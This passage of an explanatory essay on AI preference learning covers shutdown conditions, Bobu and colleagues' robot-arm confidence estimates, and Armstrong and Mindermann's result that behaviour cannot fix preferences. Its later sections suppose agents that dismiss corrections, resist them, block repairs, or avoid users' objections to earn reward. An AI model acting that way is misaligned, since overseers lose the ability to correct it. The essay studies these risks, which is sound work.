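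*Human Control* (2023) proves that uncertain agents accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. These are hard to meet in a household. A parent may tell the robot to stop because of something happening behind it, or press the button by mistake.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

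Carey's robot and the one that doesn't know about night driving both treat their own set of hypotheses as complete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot arm that tests this assumption. For each set of preferences θ it can consider, it uses this model of how people guide the arm:

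P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the movement under θ)

Here β measures how well θ explains what the person does. When β is zero, every movement is equally likely, and when it is high, the person nearly always chooses low-cost movements. Many methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it along with θ and treats it as a measure of confidence. If β is low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the movement.

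Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot assigned high confidence to the right preference in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it assigned low confidence to every hypothesis.

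The method failed when a known feature happened to match the missing one. From a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop lowered this confidence. The night driver's coffee orders mislead the robot in the same way, because another explanation fits them. Varied situations can help separate the two explanations.

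Good demonstrations can also look inconsistent. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration often left the robot unsure, but all 12 together pointed to the right preference.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

When somebody pushes the arm during a task, the robot has to respond quickly. It compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

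β̂ = k ÷ [2λ × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the weakest push²)]

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's distance from the table. If someone presses down with a strength of 1.2 when 1 would have been enough, the squares of the two strengths differ by 0.44. If they twist the cup upright with a strength of 5, and happen to lower it as far as a push of 1 could have, the squares differ by 24. The confidence is then about 55 times lower, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot scales down its learning accordingly.

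In a study with 12 people, the robot started each task with an incorrect objective, which made it carry the cup too high in some tasks and hold it at the wrong angle in others. When the robot had a feature for the problem, it learned equally well with or without the confidence estimate. When it had no such feature, the estimate significantly reduced both the robot's regret and the unintended changes that participants noticed.

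Participants didn't report a significant improvement in how well the robot completed the task or understood them. This makes sense, because a robot that detects a correction it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wants. The results also suggest that the estimate doesn't interfere with fixing a wrong weight on a known feature, which is what a reversed preference usually requires.

The agent still has to decide what to do with a correction it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask when it is working with someone, or dismiss the correction when it is doing a task on its own near a person. Dismissal is risky if the agent's original rules may be wrong. A safer response is to comply for now, keep its rules unchanged, and ask what the correction was about.

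Merker and colleagues' targeted questions don't solve this problem, because their robot can ask only about features already on its list.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal preferences

Adding features wouldn't solve every problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want. An observer sees only the behaviour, which results from both a reward function and a *planner*, their term for the process that turns wants into actions, including all of a person's biases.

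| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What they drink |
|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | Picks what they want most | Iced tea |
| Anything except iced tea | Picks what they want least | Iced tea |
| Nothing in particular | Picks iced tea out of habit | Iced tea |

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more kitchens doesn't help, because different pairs of planner and reward function can predict the same choices everywhere. If an agent tries to act on the person's wants without assuming anything about how they choose, then whatever it does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

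Scientists often prefer the simplest of several equally accurate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposites.

Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one. A program for "this person does whatever they do and wants nothing" needs only a description of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic explanation also has to separate the person's wants from their biases. Their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short description.

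They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, such as the assumption that people usually choose drinks they like. Observation can't supply such an assumption, because every observation is also compatible with its opposite. People make similar assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

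### What this means for explicit corrections

A user's corrections are also behaviour, so an agent has to assume how they relate to what the user wants. Someone who says "I wanted a cold one" could want hot drinks and always say the opposite. The reply counts against the agent's hot-drinks rule if the agent assumes that replies are usually right, and in the rule's favour if it assumes that they are usually wrong. More replies can't show which assumption is correct.

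Correction can still work. CLIPR and PAHF build in the necessary assumption that the user's answers are generally truthful. With that assumption, one clear sentence from the user can distinguish a preference from its opposite. The Armstrong–Mindermann result implies only that designers have to supply the assumption, and that an agent can't confirm it from the same user's replies.

The assumption should also be modest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An agent that treats each answer as final would adopt rules that depend on the order of its questions or on which arguments the person had already heard.

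### From drinks to wider values

Armstrong and Mindermann expect AI systems to take on tasks such as planning cities, evaluating policies and helping to run companies. Specifications for these tasks can be missing, reversed or contradictory too, but household experiments make recovery much easier:

| | Household experiments | Wider values |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a mistake | The user sees the wrong drink at once | Harm may appear years later, and people may disagree about whether it is harm |
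| Cost of a mistake | One drink or a misplaced pan | Possibly many people's health or income |
| Undoing it | Bring another drink | Sometimes impossible |
| Checking a repair | An answer key or a fixed profile | No agreed right answer |
| Resistance to correction | The agent gains nothing by keeping its old rules | Correction may stop the agent from achieving its goal |

The logical results also apply to value learning, because they don't depend on the drinks example. An agent can't learn that something is true if it assigns it zero probability, whether it concerns caffeine or fairness. Normative assumptions matter at least as much when people's preferences are more complicated.

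Household agents' recovery rates don't carry over to decisions that nobody can reverse, because these agents recover by making mistakes and hearing about them. Even the single mistake per preference change that PAHF's proof allows is too many. CLIPR's intervention gate first checks after a batch of decisions, so it wouldn't be much use to a city that builds one dam.

When mistakes are irreversible, more of the protection has to come before the agent acts. The agent can look for situations that its specification's writer didn't foresee, ask about them, and avoid actions on which its hypotheses conflict. Each has drawbacks, and none reliably catches a reversed rule that applies to a familiar situation. To guard against such a rule, people need to inspect the specification or stop the agent in time.

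We also learn little about resistance to correction from household agents. CLIPR's repair loop resembles Carey's built-in switch because ordinary code runs the checks and replaces the list. The language model also has no reason to interfere when the rules are about drinks. But the model judges whether failures are worth investigating and whether an answer calls for new rules. A system whose goals favoured keeping the old rules could block the repair at either step.

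Researchers could test some of these differences in a simulated household. They could let a tidying agent throw things away, so that a wrong rule causes permanent losses, and have the simulated user discover each loss only weeks later. They could also give the agent points for finished chores and make every correction use up working time, to see whether the agent starts avoiding the user's questions and objections.
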